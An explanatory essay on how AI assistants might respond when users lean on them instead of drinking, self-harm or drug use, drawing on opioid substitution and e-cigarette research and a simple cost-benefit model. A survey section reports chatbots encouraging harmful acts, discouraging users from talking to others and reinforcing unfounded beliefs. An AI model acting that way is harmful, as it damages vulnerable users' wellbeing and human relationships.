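# How an AI assistant should respond when a user relies on it instead of doing something riskier

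## When a user talks to an assistant instead of doing something riskier

Some people talk to an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude, which is available at any hour, when they would otherwise drink, hurt themselves or take drugs alone. For them the assistant is a safer substitute, and the companies that build assistants have to decide how their products should respond. The assistant can keep talking without requiring the user to seek other help. It can encourage the user to seek support from friends, a peer group, a clinician or a helpline. It can also do both, but pressing too often or at the wrong moment may drive the user away, leaving them with neither the assistant nor the other help. Doctors faced a similar choice when they began prescribing methadone to people who used heroin.

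Three invented users show how much the cases can differ. Ruth drinks heavily when she is alone in the evening, but lately she has spent some evenings chatting with an assistant instead. Sam writes to an assistant when he feels the urge to hurt himself, and he has told nobody else about the self-harm. Theo takes drugs at weekends. He used to ask his dealer about doses and combinations, and now he asks an assistant.

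Real people describe situations like Ruth's. In *User Perspectives on Conversational Agents for Preventive Alcohol Self-Help*, De Vries, Begeman and colleagues (2026) talked to 12 Dutch adults, most of them users of an online programme for cutting down on alcohol. One imagined waking at 2:30 in the morning with a craving and having something to turn to. Others thought a conversation might distract them enough to resist, even if the craving stayed. They were describing what they hoped a tool could do, and few of the 12 strongly intended to use one, so the study is evidence that the need exists, but not that chatting reduces drinking.

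Some real people also resemble Sam. Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, surveyed 202 American adults who had recent mental-health problems and had used a chatbot for emotional support. About a fifth had hurt themselves without suicidal intent in the past year. When asked why they turned to AI, 62.4% said they did not want to burden or worry another person, while 40.1% said they had nobody they trusted to talk to. So some had a trusted person and kept quiet anyway. Vecchione (2025), in *What Happens When People Turn to Chatbots for Therapy?*, interviewed people who gave similar reasons. They described panicking at two in the morning when no friend was awake, and feeling ashamed of always being the one who complains. Sam's complete silence is less typical, since 71.3% of the survey's respondents were in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both.

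If talking to the assistant helps Ruth, she goes an evening without drinking. Theo takes the drug whether he asks the assistant or the dealer, so he benefits only if the assistant's answers are better than the dealer's.

### Terms from medicine and philosophy

Theo needs harm reduction, an approach that lowers the damage a behaviour does without requiring the person to stop it. *Principles of Harm Reduction*, a chapter on tobacco policy from the National Academies, the American scientific advisory body, defines such a policy by two features. It assumes that the behaviour may continue, and it aims to lower the total of bad consequences, including those that come from continuing. A policy can fit this definition without reducing harm, and theory can seldom settle in advance whether it will. *Harm reduction principles for healthcare settings* lists syringe exchanges, opioid substitution and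 e-cigarettes among its examples. *Online drug user-led harm reduction in Hungary* says that information alone can also count as harm reduction for people who neither inject nor have an addiction.

Ruth and Sam look more like patients in substitution treatment, where medical staff replace a dangerous drug with a safer one of similar effect. In *Reduction of HIV transmission through drug-dependence treatment* (2004), the World Health Organization (WHO) called nicotine replacement for smokers the most widely used form of this treatment. The resemblance is limited, though. For the opioid version, now called opioid agonist maintenance treatment, WHO (2026) requires rigorously evaluated medicines, accredited professionals and defined treatment goals. A chat that Ruth starts at home meets none of those conditions, and it does not act on her body as alcohol does.

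Talking to an assistant can displace, or take the place of, another activity. This helps Ruth when it displaces drinking alone, and hurts her when it displaces a phone call to her sister or an appointment with a doctor. Users complain of the harmful kind. In *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026) sorted posts from two Reddit communities about AI harm and chatbot addiction. The largest theme, at about 15% of the posts they classified, was "Addiction, Dependency and Relational Displacement". People join such communities because something has gone wrong, so the figure doesn't measure how common the problem is among users in general. An hour of chat looks the same whichever activity it displaced, so telling helpful displacement from harmful requires knowing what the user would have done without the assistant.

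Reliance is weaker than dependence. Ruth relies on the assistant in that she uses it regularly and it does a job for her. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI models, does not count long emotional exchanges as dependency if the user keeps other sources of support and goes on functioning day to day. One sign of dependence is feeling uneasy, anxious or upset when the chatbot is unavailable, which is an item in the questionnaires that *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) examined with young adults. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, uses the term "emotional reliance" for attachment to a model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites the company's estimate that about 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened attachment. Ruth is probably not dependent by these standards if she still sees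 her friends and gets to work. Sam is harder to classify. He has no other support, so the exemption in *Who's in Charge?* does not cover him, but he may well have been just as alone before he used the chatbot.

Steering can turn into paternalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002) proposes three conditions for it: the act interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, the person has not consented, and the only reason for the act is a belief that the person will benefit. Imposing requirements clearly interferes, so refusing to talk to Ruth until she books an appointment would qualify. Mentioning a support group normally would not, because giving her information leaves the choice with her.

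Soft paternalism overrides a choice that is uninformed or not voluntary, while hard paternalism overrides one that is both informed and voluntary. In John Stuart Mill's standard example, a man is about to step onto a damaged bridge, and nobody can warn him because he speaks another language. A soft paternalist would hold him back just long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage. A hard paternalist might keep holding him even if he knows. Interrupting Sam when he is too distressed to weigh anything is soft paternalism. If Ruth soberly says that she has tried two support groups and disliked both, pressing her to try a third is hard paternalism. Philosophers disagree about whether hard paternalism is ever justified, and a written policy for assistants has to take a position.

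### Harm per act and harm across a population

Arguments about safer substitutes often run together the harm of a single act and the total harm across everyone who performs it. Robert MacCoun, a scholar of drug policy, pulled them apart. MacCoun and Martin (2008), in *Drug Use and Drug Policy in a Prohibition Regime*, write the relation as

Macro harm = micro harm × prevalence × quantity

where micro harm is the average harm of one dose, prevalence is the number of users and quantity is how much each consumes. Caulkins, Reuter and Coulson (2011), in *Basing drug scheduling decisions on scientific ranking of harmfulness*, give a blunt example: cyanide is worse than alcohol for the person who swallows it, and alcohol is much the larger problem for society.

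The three factors also affect one another. A less dangerous product may attract people who would never have started, keep people who would have quit, and bring back some who already had. Total harm can then rise even as harm per use falls. Tobacco researchers use the term "risk/use equilibrium" for the point at which extra use cancels the gain. How often total harm rises has to be measured. Cars are a reassuring example. The National Academies chapter reports that drivers of safer cars do speed more, but one study found that air bags cut road deaths by between 13.8% and 26.1%. Deaths among pedestrians and cyclists went up, so some of the harm fell on people who had no air bag.

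With assistants, this problem would probably arise because a warm, always-available companion suits Ruth and also suits many people who had no drinking to displace. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the assistant spares Ruth 30 units of harm a month, but for each Ruth, twenty other users each suffer 2 units because they spend an evening chatting instead of seeing a friend. The result is a net loss of 10 units, although the assistant did exactly the right thing for Ruth. However, MacCoun and Martin point out that the harms of drug use fall disproportionately on a small group of very heavy users. If the risks that assistants displace follow the same pattern, a rule that suits the typical user could take a working substitute away from the few who have most to lose.

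### Accepting compared with sending the user elsewhere

For a single user the comparison needs six quantities. Let *n* be the number of risky episodes the user would have in a month without the assistant, *h* the harm of each, and *d* the share of them that the assistant displaces. Let *c* be the assistant's own costs over the month, in the same units as *h*: lost human contact, bad advice and delayed treatment. Accepting the role then yields

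*d* × *n* × *h* − *c*

The alternative is to send the user elsewhere, so that the assistant stops serving as the substitute and points to some other support. Let *a* be the chance that the user takes up that support and *e* the share of episodes it prevents. Sending the user elsewhere yields

*a* × *e* × *n* × *h*

In Ruth's case, again with invented numbers, she would have eight evenings of heavy drinking a month without the assistant (*n* = 8), each doing 10 units of harm (*h* = 10). Chatting displaces half of them (*d* = 0.5) but does 10 units of harm itself (*c* = 10). Accepting her reliance therefore prevents 40 units of harm and adds 10, for a net reduction of 30. A support group would prevent 70% of the episodes (*e* = 0.7), or 56 units of harm, if she goes and none if she stays at home. Sending her there does better only if her chance of going (*a*) exceeds 30/56, or about 0.54. She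 must therefore be more likely than not to go, even though the example assumes that the group prevents more drinking than the assistant does and causes no harm.

The threshold is sensitive to the inputs. If chatting displaces only a quarter of Ruth's episodes, accepting yields 10, and an 18% chance that she joins the group justifies sending her. If the assistant's downsides total 40, accepting yields nothing, and any chance that she joins is enough.

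Little is known about *a*, and the available evidence does not favour a bare referral. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 89.1% of respondents had seen a chatbot suggest professional or crisis support, but these suggestions had no detectable link with contacting a professional (odds ratio 1.09, where 1 means no association). Suggestions to contact a friend, relative or peer were associated with contacting a trusted person (odds ratio 2.00). The survey relied on people's recall at a single point in time, and people already inclined to call a friend may have prompted the chatbot to suggest it. Still, this evidence does not support assuming that more than half of users will follow a referral.

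Accepting a user's reliance and also steering her toward other help can work better than doing either alone. Suppose Ruth keeps using the assistant and also joins the group, and that their effects are independent. The assistant prevents half of her episodes and the group prevents 70% of the rest, so together they prevent 85%, worth 68 units. Subtracting 10 units for the assistant's drawbacks leaves her 58 units better off. If she ignores the suggestion to join, she is still 30 units better off. If *a* is the chance that she follows it, doing both yields 30 + 28*a* on average, which is more than accepting alone whenever *a* is above zero.

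That result assumes that the steering does no harm. But it could annoy some users so much that they leave, find no other help and go back to their old habits. The last column of the table gives the share of users who could leave this way before doing both becomes worse than the better of the two simple options.

| Chance of taking up other support (*a*) | Accepting only | Sending elsewhere | Doing both | Share who could leave |
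|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30 | 5.6 | 32.8 | 9% |
| 0.2 | 30 | 11.2 | 35.6 | 16% |
| 0.54 | 30 | 30.2 | 45.1 | 33% |
| 0.8 | 30 | 44.8 | 52.4 | 15% |

When few users would follow a suggestion, making it gains little, and making it badly could easily do more harm than good. The table also assumes that *a* is the same whether or not the assistant stays available. The best argument for sending people away is that *a* is lower when the assistant stays, because a user who already has some comfort may see less reason to look for more. If Ruth would join the group with probability 0.7 once the chats stopped, but only 0.2 while they continued, sending her away yields 39.2 and doing both yields 35.6.

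The calculation is different for Theo because the assistant displaces none of his drug use. That makes *d* zero, so the formula for accepting leaves only the downside. He could still benefit if the assistant lowers *h*, the harm of each weekend he uses drugs. If good information lowers *h* from 10 to 8 and he uses on four weekends, the total harm drops from 40 to 32. If the same information makes him confident enough to use on six, the total rises to 48.

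### What the assistant cannot observe

An assistant can't observe any of the six quantities directly. It has only the user's words and perhaps a record of when and how often the user writes. If Ruth is candid about how often she drinks and how bad it gets, the assistant can roughly estimate *n* and *h*. To estimate *a* and *e*, it would need to know whether there is a group near her, whether she would go, and whether it would help.

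The harms in *c* mostly happen where the assistant can't see them. For example, the chat may not show that Ruth never called her sister. Bad advice does appear in the chat, but the user may not recognise it as harmful. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 54.0% of respondents said a chatbot had ever encouraged or normalised something harmful, discouraged them from talking to other people, or reinforced an unfounded belief. Only 3.0% said that their conversations were often harmful.

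The hardest quantity to estimate is *d*, because nobody, including Ruth, can observe what she would have done on a Tuesday if she hadn't chatted. She may say she would have been drinking, and she may be right, but she might also have gone to bed. Researchers can estimate *d* for a group by comparing people who have access to an assistant with similar people who do not. They cannot make that comparison from posts and chat logs. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell from their data whether AI caused distress, made existing trouble worse, or was a way of coping.

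## Methadone and buprenorphine as substitutes for heroin

Researchers have followed large numbers of heroin users through periods with and without a substitute. American clinics have used methadone as a heroin substitute since 1964, and the US regulator approved buprenorphine for the same purpose in 2002. For much of that time, doctors disagreed about whether to supply the substitute for as long as it helps or only briefly, to help patients reach abstinence.

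### How the medicines work

Heroin activates opioid receptors in the brain. People who take it regularly develop tolerance, needing more for the same effect, and they fall ill with withdrawal when it wears off. Methadone and buprenorphine are opioid agonists, drugs that activate the same receptors. A daily dose keeps the receptors active enough to prevent withdrawal and reduce craving. It also blunts the effect of any heroin the patient takes, because the medicine already occupies many of the receptors and keeps tolerance high.

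Methadone works as a substitute for heroin partly because the body clears it slowly. Domzaridou, Carr and colleagues (2022), in *Non-fatal overdose risk during and after opioid agonist treatment*, put its half-life, the time the body takes to clear half a dose, at 8 to 59 hours. Methadone is a full agonist, so a larger dose has a larger effect, including on breathing, and opioid overdoses kill mainly by stopping breathing. Buprenorphine is a partial agonist, so its effect on breathing levels off as the dose rises. This makes it safer, although other drugs can undo some of that advantage.

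Patients are also more likely to leave treatment on buprenorphine than on methadone. *Prior National Drug Abuse Treatment Clinical Trials Network (CTN) opioid use disorder* (Shulman, Weiss and colleagues, 2021) reviews two decades of trials by an American research network. In one trial, 74% of people assigned to methadone were still in treatment after 24 weeks, compared with 46% of those assigned to buprenorphine. A substitute that is safer per dose can therefore protect fewer people if they don't stay on it.

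### Deaths in and out of treatment

*Mortality risk during and after opioid substitution treatment* (Sordo, Barrio and colleagues, 2017) combined 19 studies covering 122,885 people treated with methadone and 15,831 treated with buprenorphine. Patients died at a rate of 11.3 per 1,000 person-years while on methadone and 36.1 while off it (a person-year is one person followed for one year). For buprenorphine, the rates were 4.3 on treatment and 9.5 off it. The difference for methadone was proportionally larger for overdose deaths, at 2.6 per 1,000 person-years on treatment and 12.7 off it.

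Santo, Clark and colleagues (2021) found a similar result in a larger review, *Association of Opioid Agonist Treatment With All-Cause Mortality*. They pooled 36 cohorts with 749,634 people and found that the death rate during treatment was 0.47 times the rate outside it. Suicide was also about half as common during treatment.

Death rates varied a good deal around these averages over time. Some of the studies in the review by Sordo and colleagues reported deaths separately for the first four weeks of treatment and the first four weeks after it ended. The table gives deaths from all causes per 1,000 person-years. Only a few studies contributed to these figures, so they don't average out to the overall rates above.

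| Period | Methadone | Buprenorphine |
|---|---|---|
| First four weeks of treatment | 11.4 | 4.5 |
| Rest of treatment | 5.8 | 4.5 |
| First four weeks after stopping | 32.1 | 32.0 |
| Later time out of treatment | 13.5 | 10.9 |

Starting methadone is risky because the drug builds up over several days, sometimes beyond what the patient can tolerate, and because some patients are still taking heroin. Stopping either medicine is risky because tolerance falls, so a patient who goes back to their previous dose of heroin may die. A rate of 32 deaths per 1,000 person-years means about 2.5 deaths per 1,000 people in the four weeks after they stop, compared with fewer than 0.5 in an average four weeks of established methadone treatment. Patients who repeatedly start and stop methadone go through both dangerous periods each time.

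In Scotland, deaths rose steeply even though the death rate remained lower among people on treatment. *Cohort Profile*, a description of a Scottish research dataset, reports that average mortality was 70% lower on treatment than off it. Drug-related deaths among the people it covers rose from 6.36 per 1,000 person-years in 2011–12 to 21.45 in 2019–20, and the risk of death grew both on and off treatment.

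### Overdoses in English primary care

Nonfatal overdoses are more common than fatal ones, so researchers have more of them to count. Domzaridou and colleagues linked the records of 20,898 patients in England, whose family doctors prescribed methadone or buprenorphine between 1998 and 2017, to hospital admissions for overdose. Patients had 51.7 admissions per 100 person-years in the first four weeks of treatment, 9.6 during the rest of treatment, and 104 in the four weeks after stopping. After the researchers weighted the data, the rate was 5.6 times higher in the first four weeks than during the rest of treatment, and 13.4 times higher in the four weeks after stopping.

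The last figure, 13.4, is not a reliable estimate of how much stopping treatment multiplies a patient's risk. The weighting adjusted for differences between methadone and buprenorphine patients, but not for differences between people who stopped treatment and people who stayed. The figure also counts every admission, so patients who overdose repeatedly have a large influence on it. When the researchers counted only each patient's first overdose, the unadjusted ratio was 2.9 after stopping and 1.6 at the start of treatment. Among patients with more than three years of follow-up, the risk of a first overdose was no higher after stopping than during established treatment (hazard ratio 0.86, confidence interval 0.73 to 1.01).

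The records also don't show exactly who had stopped treatment. The study counted a gap of more than 14 days between prescriptions as time out of treatment, but some patients with such gaps had moved to another clinic or gone to prison.

### How much of the danger comes from stopping

Lost tolerance is one explanation for the peak after treatment. Another is selection, since people may stop treatment because something has already gone wrong. Suppose a patient goes back to heroin, stops collecting prescriptions and overdoses a week later. The records will show an overdose after treatment stopped, but the relapse came first and may have caused both.

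Evidence from Australia suggests that selection explains some of the difference in death rates during and after treatment. *Mortality during and after specialist alcohol and other drug treatment* covers people in New South Wales who sought help with opioids. Their death rate was 0.43 per 100 person-years during counselling and 1.07 afterwards. A drug effect can't explain that difference, because ending counselling doesn't lower tolerance. The relative difference was smaller for agonist treatment, at 0.84 against 1.21. Only eight people died during counselling, and counselling may itself have protected people, but the result is what one would expect if patients who are doing badly tend to drop out of whatever treatment they are in. Selection may also help explain why Santo and colleagues found cancer deaths 28% less common during agonist treatment, since it is hard to see how methadone could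 prevent them except by bringing people into contact with doctors.

Selection probably can't explain everything, though. Sordo and colleagues report that in five methadone cohorts that adjusted for differences between patients, the gap in mortality stayed the same or grew. This is only modestly reassuring, because the studies mostly measured those differences at the start rather than when patients left. A better argument is that drug deaths also peak after people leave prison. Prisoners also come out with reduced tolerance, but their release dates don't depend on whether they have just relapsed.

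A large randomised trial would show whether stopping treatment raises the risk of overdose, and by how much, but withholding a treatment that works would be unethical. The 15 randomised trials that Santo and colleagues found had only 3,852 participants in total, too few to measure the effect on deaths reliably. On current evidence, stopping probably does raise the risk of overdose for a while, but by much less than 13.4 times for a typical patient.

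### Maintenance or detoxification

For decades, American treatment usually began with detoxification, a short course of medicine to get the patient through withdrawal, followed by counselling or a mutual-support group. Two early trials that Shulman and colleagues describe reflected this approach, counting patients as successes if they completed detoxification and had a clean urine test on day 13. A third compared tapers (gradual reductions in dose) of 7 and 28 days. On the day the taper ended, 44% of patients in the 7-day group tested clean, against 30% in the 28-day group. Three months later, only about 12% to 14% of patients in each group were still in the study and testing clean.

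Kakko and colleagues tested maintenance treatment in Stockholm, in *1-year retention and social function after buprenorphine-assisted relapse prevention treatment* (2003). They randomised 40 people with heroin dependence either to daily buprenorphine for a year or to a six-day withdrawal treatment followed by a daily placebo. Both groups received intensive psychosocial therapy. HealthDay's *Drug may offer alternative for heroin addicts* reported that after a year three-quarters of the buprenorphine group were still in treatment, while everyone on placebo had dropped out. Retention is a weak measure, since people on placebo had little reason to keep coming. The deaths matter more, and according to BioWorld they all occurred in the placebo group. With 20 people in each group, the trial was too small to estimate precisely how many lives buprenorphine saves, but selection can't easily explain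 the difference.

A larger American trial enrolled 653 people who mainly used prescription opioids. They took buprenorphine for two weeks and tapered off over the next two, and 93% of them were using opioids again within eight weeks of the taper. Those who relapsed could then restart buprenorphine for 12 weeks, and about half did well while taking it. Extra counselling made no significant difference in either phase.

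Results were more encouraging at longer follow-up. Researchers reached 375 of the participants after three and a half years, and 31.7% were abstaining from opioids without any agonist medicine. Another 29.4% were taking the medicine and were no longer dependent on other opioids. So some people do leave treatment successfully, though a short taper at the outset is a poor way to achieve this. Vinkers, Kupka and colleagues (2024) report a relapse rate of 71% after agonist treatment ends in *Discontinuation of psychotropic medication*. They advise considering a taper only if the patient wants one and the risk of relapse seems limited.

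### How to taper, and how people actually stop

Patients who do want to stop need to know when to start tapering and how fast to go. Bozinoff, Men and colleagues (2022), in *Prescribing Characteristics Associated With Opioid Overdose Following Buprenorphine Taper*, followed 5,774 people in Ontario for up to 18 months after a taper. People whose dose fell by no more than 2 mg a month had 6.95 overdoses per 100 person-years, compared with 17.27 for those whose dose fell by more than 4 mg a month. Longer pauses between reductions were also associated with fewer overdoses. People who started the taper after at least a year of treatment had 6.73 overdoses per 100 person-years, compared with 10.35 for those who started sooner.

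Selection is a problem here too, because patients who are coping can keep to a slow schedule that relapsing patients may abandon. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on tapers that had reached a dose of 2 mg or less. The advantage of going slowly remained, but the advantage of waiting a year was no longer statistically significant. The finding on speed was also weaker under a different statistical model. A slow taper looks like sensible advice, but the evidence for the one-year threshold is weaker.

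Two-thirds of the people in the study overdosed, returned to treatment or received a prescription for another opioid within 18 months. Most of these people had returned to treatment, which is a fairly safe outcome of an attempt to stop. About 6% of the whole group overdosed.

Careful tapers are unusual in practice. In the Ontario cohort studied in *Retention in Opioid Agonist Therapy Among First Nations People* (Holton, Hamzat and colleagues, 2025), fewer than one in ten discontinued courses showed signs of a taper. Half of all methadone courses ended within 71 days, and half of buprenorphine courses within 42. Retention varies a lot between places. *Retention of patients in opioid substitution treatment* (O'Connor, Cousins and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 67 studies and found that a median of about 57% of patients were still in treatment after one year and 38.4% after three.

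The people in most danger may leave treatment soonest. *Methadone vs Buprenorphine-Naloxone in Opioid Overdose Survivors* (Kleinman, Larney and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,882 people in Ontario who started treatment within a year of an overdose. The median time to stopping was 25 days on methadone and 16 on buprenorphine, and about 88% had stopped within a year. Over that year, 5.6% of the methadone group and 7.1% of the buprenorphine group died. Of the 375 deaths, 50 happened while the person was still taking the medicine they had started on, but these patients spent so little of the year in treatment that most deaths would have fallen outside it anyway. For most of these patients, staying in treatment for more than a few weeks was a more pressing problem than deciding when to leave it.

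One trial should eventually improve the advice on stopping treatment. CTN-0100, run by the same American network, has a discontinuation phase for stable patients who have decided to stop, including people with at least a year on buprenorphine. It randomly assigns those on daily buprenorphine to taper that dose or to switch to a long-acting injection that wears off gradually, and it tests whether a recovery app helps. The main outcome is whether patients come off the medicine and avoid relapse for six months. CTN Library's *Protocol Update* (2024) reported 70 places still to fill in September 2024, and the registry entry, Veeva's *Optimizing retention duration and discontinuation strategies for opioid use disorder*, now lists the trial as active but no longer recruiting. No results on discontinuation have appeared, and they won't show whether stopping is better than staying on treatment, because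 the trial doesn't randomise anyone to stay.

### Does maintenance prolong dependence?

People who favour abstinence object that methadone replaces one dependence with another, since the patient still needs an opioid every day and falls ill without it. Many patients share the worry. Bozinoff and colleagues list loss of freedom, side effects, cost and not wanting to depend on a stigmatised medicine among patients' reasons for stopping. The objection is harder to answer when it concerns what happens after treatment ends. Someone who takes methadone for a year and then stops may have less tolerance than when he was using heroin, so for a few weeks he could be in more danger than if he had never started methadone.

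Defenders of maintenance can accept all of this and still recommend it. Dependence on a measured dose of a legal medicine is much less dangerous than dependence on heroin of unknown strength, and for most patients the realistic alternative is heroin, because few stay abstinent after a short taper. The danger after stopping is a reason not to cut patients off, but a weak reason to withhold treatment. Clinics and insurers have often cut patients off anyway, by limiting how long coverage lasts, requiring abstinence, or ending treatment as a punishment.

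The objection does apply to patients who could manage without the medicine. About a third of those followed up in the American trial were managing without it after three and a half years, and a doctor who never raises the possibility of stopping may leave such a person on treatment longer than necessary. But nobody can yet reliably identify these patients in advance. Bozinoff and colleagues conclude that treatment should continue for as long as patients benefit from it and want it, so the patient decides whether to stop and the doctor's job is to make stopping safer.

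### What carries over to an assistant

Part of this applies to Ruth and Sam. If a user would otherwise go back to something dangerous, reliance on the substitute is not in itself a reason to take it away. The opioid evidence also suggests being careful about abrupt withdrawal, because the weeks after losing a substitute can be worse than the long-run averages imply. Whether the same happens when people lose a chatbot is a separate question, since any harm would have to come from attachment rather than tolerance.

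The analogy does not hold where it depends on pharmacology. Someone who stays off heroin by talking to an assistant loses tolerance, so one relapse could kill him. He is in the same position as a patient who has gone through detoxification, and the evidence for treating opioid dependence without medication is poor. Another of the trials that Shulman and colleagues review tested a computer programme that combined therapy lessons with rewards for negative drug tests. The programme nearly doubled abstinence among people who used other drugs, but did not increase it among the 108 participants with opioid problems, none of whom was taking medication. Other trials found that it helped opioid patients who were also on medication. An assistant therefore has a much stronger reason to bring up treatment with someone who uses heroin than with Ruth, and it can do so while continuing to talk to him.

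A chatbot also has no known dose. A doctor can follow the advice "no more than 2 mg a month", but conversation has no equivalent unit. Forty messages might be Sam getting through one terrible night or Ruth discussing recipes. A company could taper a user's access by a tenth each week, but the opioid research would not show that this was safer than stopping at once.

Ruth's use of the assistant is also unsupervised, so nobody follows up if she stops writing to it. In England, a prescription for methadone or buprenorphine covers at most 14 days, so patients have regular contact with a doctor or pharmacist who may notice when they fail to appear.

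The lack of trial evidence matters most when a company judges its own product. Addiction researchers count retention as a success because time in treatment is associated with fewer deaths, and trials give some reason to think the treatment is responsible. General chatbots have not been tested in such trials as substitutes for alcohol or drugs, so retention alone is not evidence that they help users. A company might also find that users who leave do worse than those who stay, and conclude that the assistant was protecting them. This would be the same mistake that is easy to make with the English overdose figures, because some of those who left will have started drinking again beforehand.

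## E-cigarettes as substitutes for cigarettes

E-cigarettes are a closer match for a chatbot than methadone is, because in many countries any adult can buy one, whether or not they smoke, while doctors prescribe methadone only to people who already use opioids. An e-cigarette heats a liquid, usually containing nicotine, into an aerosol that the user inhales. Because no tobacco burns, vapers take in far fewer toxic substances than smokers and still get their nicotine.

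### Do they help people stop smoking?

Lindson, Livingstone-Banks and colleagues (2025), in *Electronic cigarettes for smoking cessation*, reviewed the trials for Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence. They included 104 studies (61 of them randomised trials) with 30,366 participants. The table gives their estimates of how many people in 100 would be off cigarettes after at least six months.

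| Alternative to nicotine e-cigarettes | Quitters per 100 with the alternative | Quitters per 100 with nicotine e-cigarettes | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicotine replacement therapy | 6 | 9 | High |
| E-cigarettes without nicotine | 6 | 8 | Moderate |
| Behavioural support alone, or no support | 4 | 7 | Low |

Nicotine replacement therapy means patches, gum and similar products. "High" certainty means the reviewers are very confident that the true effect is close to their estimate. They were less confident in the comparison with behavioural support, because participants knew which group they were in and the groups received different amounts of help. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) found that across 14 reviews, all 21 pooled comparisons favoured nicotine e-cigarettes, although many of the reviews drew on the same few trials.

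The benefit is real but modest, since about 91 of every 100 people who try to quit with e-cigarettes go on smoking. It is harder to see in national statistics. Jackson, Brown and Beard (2024), in *Associations of Prevalence of E-cigarette Use With Quit Attempts, Quit Success*, analysed surveys of smokers in England from 2007 to 2022. As more people used e-cigarettes to quit, a larger share of attempts succeeded. If vaping was the cause, it produced some 30,000 to 50,000 extra quitters a year. However, they found no clear link between e-cigarette use and the overall quit rate, or between e-cigarette use and a fall in the use of licensed treatments.

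E-cigarettes may help partly by replacing the habit of smoking as well as the nicotine. In a Canadian trial, *The Effect of 12-Week e-Cigarette Use on Smoking Abstinence at 1 Year*, 23.6% of people given nicotine e-cigarettes had not smoked in the week before the one-year visit, compared with 19.7% of those given e-cigarettes without nicotine and 9.9% of those given counselling alone. Auer, Tal and Baggio (2025), in *E-cigarettes for Smoking Cessation*, caution that participants in every group got nicotine from other sources. The result is still mildly encouraging for Ruth, because a conversation can replace the routine of evening drinking but not the alcohol.

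### Quitting cigarettes without quitting nicotine

In *A Randomized Trial of E-Cigarettes versus Nicotine-Replacement Therapy*, Hajek, Phillips-Waller and Przulj (2019) randomly assigned 886 people at English stop-smoking services to receive either an e-cigarette with a first bottle of liquid or nicotine replacement for up to three months. Both groups had weekly counselling for at least four weeks. A year later, 18.0% of the e-cigarette group had stayed off cigarettes, compared with 9.9% of the nicotine replacement group. Breath tests for carbon monoxide confirmed participants' reports.

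More people quit smoking in the e-cigarette group than in the nicotine replacement group, but fewer stopped using cigarettes, e-cigarettes and nicotine replacement altogether. Of the 79 people who quit smoking in the e-cigarette group, 63 were still vaping, so only 16 of the group's 438 members (3.7%) had given up both. In the other group, 4 of the 44 who quit were still using nicotine replacement, so 40 of 446 (9.0%) had given up both it and cigarettes. Nine of the 44 had taken up vaping, but at least 31 people (7.0%) were using neither product.

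Many people who do not quit smoking also keep vaping. According to AAFP's *Patient-Oriented Evidence That Matters*, 40% of the whole e-cigarette group in Hajek's trial were vaping after a year. More recently, *Cessation of Smoking Trial in the Emergency Department (COSTED)* reported that 39.4% of respondents in the e-cigarette group were vaping daily at six months. Only 7.2% of the whole group had verifiably stayed off cigarettes throughout those six months.

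Some of these people might have quit nicotine altogether if e-cigarettes had not existed. *Role of e-cigarettes and pharmacotherapy during attempts to quit cigarette smoking*, an American study of attempts to quit in 2013–16, is consistent with this. Smokers who had used e-cigarettes to quit were about as likely as other quitters to have been off cigarettes for at least a year (9.6% against 9.5%), but less likely to be off all tobacco products, including e-cigarettes (3.2% against 7.2%). However, these smokers chose their own method, and these figures are not adjusted for how dependent they were. The randomised trials are better evidence on whether e-cigarettes help people stop smoking.

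Whether a smoker gains by switching to e-cigarettes depends on when they would otherwise have quit. Phillips (2009), in *Debunking the claim that abstinence is usually healthier for smokers than switching*, argues that even people who would eventually have given up nicotine usually gain by switching, because they would have smoked in the meantime. If vaping does 5% of the harm of smoking, 20 years of vaping are as harmful as one more year of cigarettes. On that assumption, switching is worse only for people who would otherwise have quit nicotine almost at once.

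Continued vaping may also protect people from relapse. Hajek, Przulj and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing use of e‐cigarettes after stopping smoking and relapse*, looked at people in the 2019 trial who were not smoking at six months. By the end of the year, 37.6% of those in the e-cigarette group had relapsed, compared with 52.2% in the nicotine replacement group. The comparison leaves out everyone who was smoking at six months, so it loses some of the benefit of randomisation, and people who quit with e-cigarettes may differ from people who quit with patches. The follow-up was also short and relied on participants' own reports. Even so, the result gives doctors some reason not to press people who have quit smoking to give up vaping too.

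Auer and colleagues suggest that doctors ask each patient whether they want to stop smoking and whether they also want to stop using nicotine. Someone who wants only to stop smoking could use an e-cigarette, and someone who wants to stop both could take varenicline or cytisine, which contain no nicotine. An assistant could similarly ask Ruth whether she wants to drink less and whether she minds relying on a chatbot to do it.

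### Smoking and vaping at the same time

A safer product can also help less than expected if people use it alongside the old one. In Hajek's 2019 trial, about 175 people in the e-cigarette group (40%) were still vaping after a year, but only 63 of them counted as having quit smoking. Some of the other 110 or so had probably stopped too late to meet the trial's strict definition, but many must have been both smoking and vaping. Among people in the e-cigarette group who were not abstinent in the second half of the year, 12.8% had verifiably cut their smoking by at least half.

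Glantz (2025), in *Plain language summary of meta analysis of ecigs and disease available*, argues that e-cigarettes may increase overall harm once such dual use is counted. He relies on a 2024 analysis, written with two colleagues, of 107 papers about disease among people who vape, smoke or do both. These comparisons may have the same selection problem as the methadone studies. Some smokers may start vaping because they already have a cough, and heavy smokers may be more likely to need both products. Statistical adjustment for smoking may not remove these differences.

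The Cochrane review contains a little contrary evidence. In one trial, people who used both products had lower carbon monoxide levels than people who only smoked. In a small study without a control group, carbon monoxide fell in people who quit or at least halved their smoking, but not in those who cut down less. We would expect this if e-cigarettes help mainly by reducing how many cigarettes people smoke.

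### Young people who never smoked

*Toxicity and Appeal of Flavoured E-Cigarettes and Flavour Ban Outcomes* (Everaert, Lardon and colleagues, 2026) reports that daily vaping among Belgians aged 15 to 24 rose from 0.6% in 2018 to 6.3% in 2023–24. Only 53.9% of e-cigarette users in that age group had a history of smoking, compared with roughly nine in ten older users. The other young users had no smoking habit to replace, although some might have started smoking if they couldn't vape.

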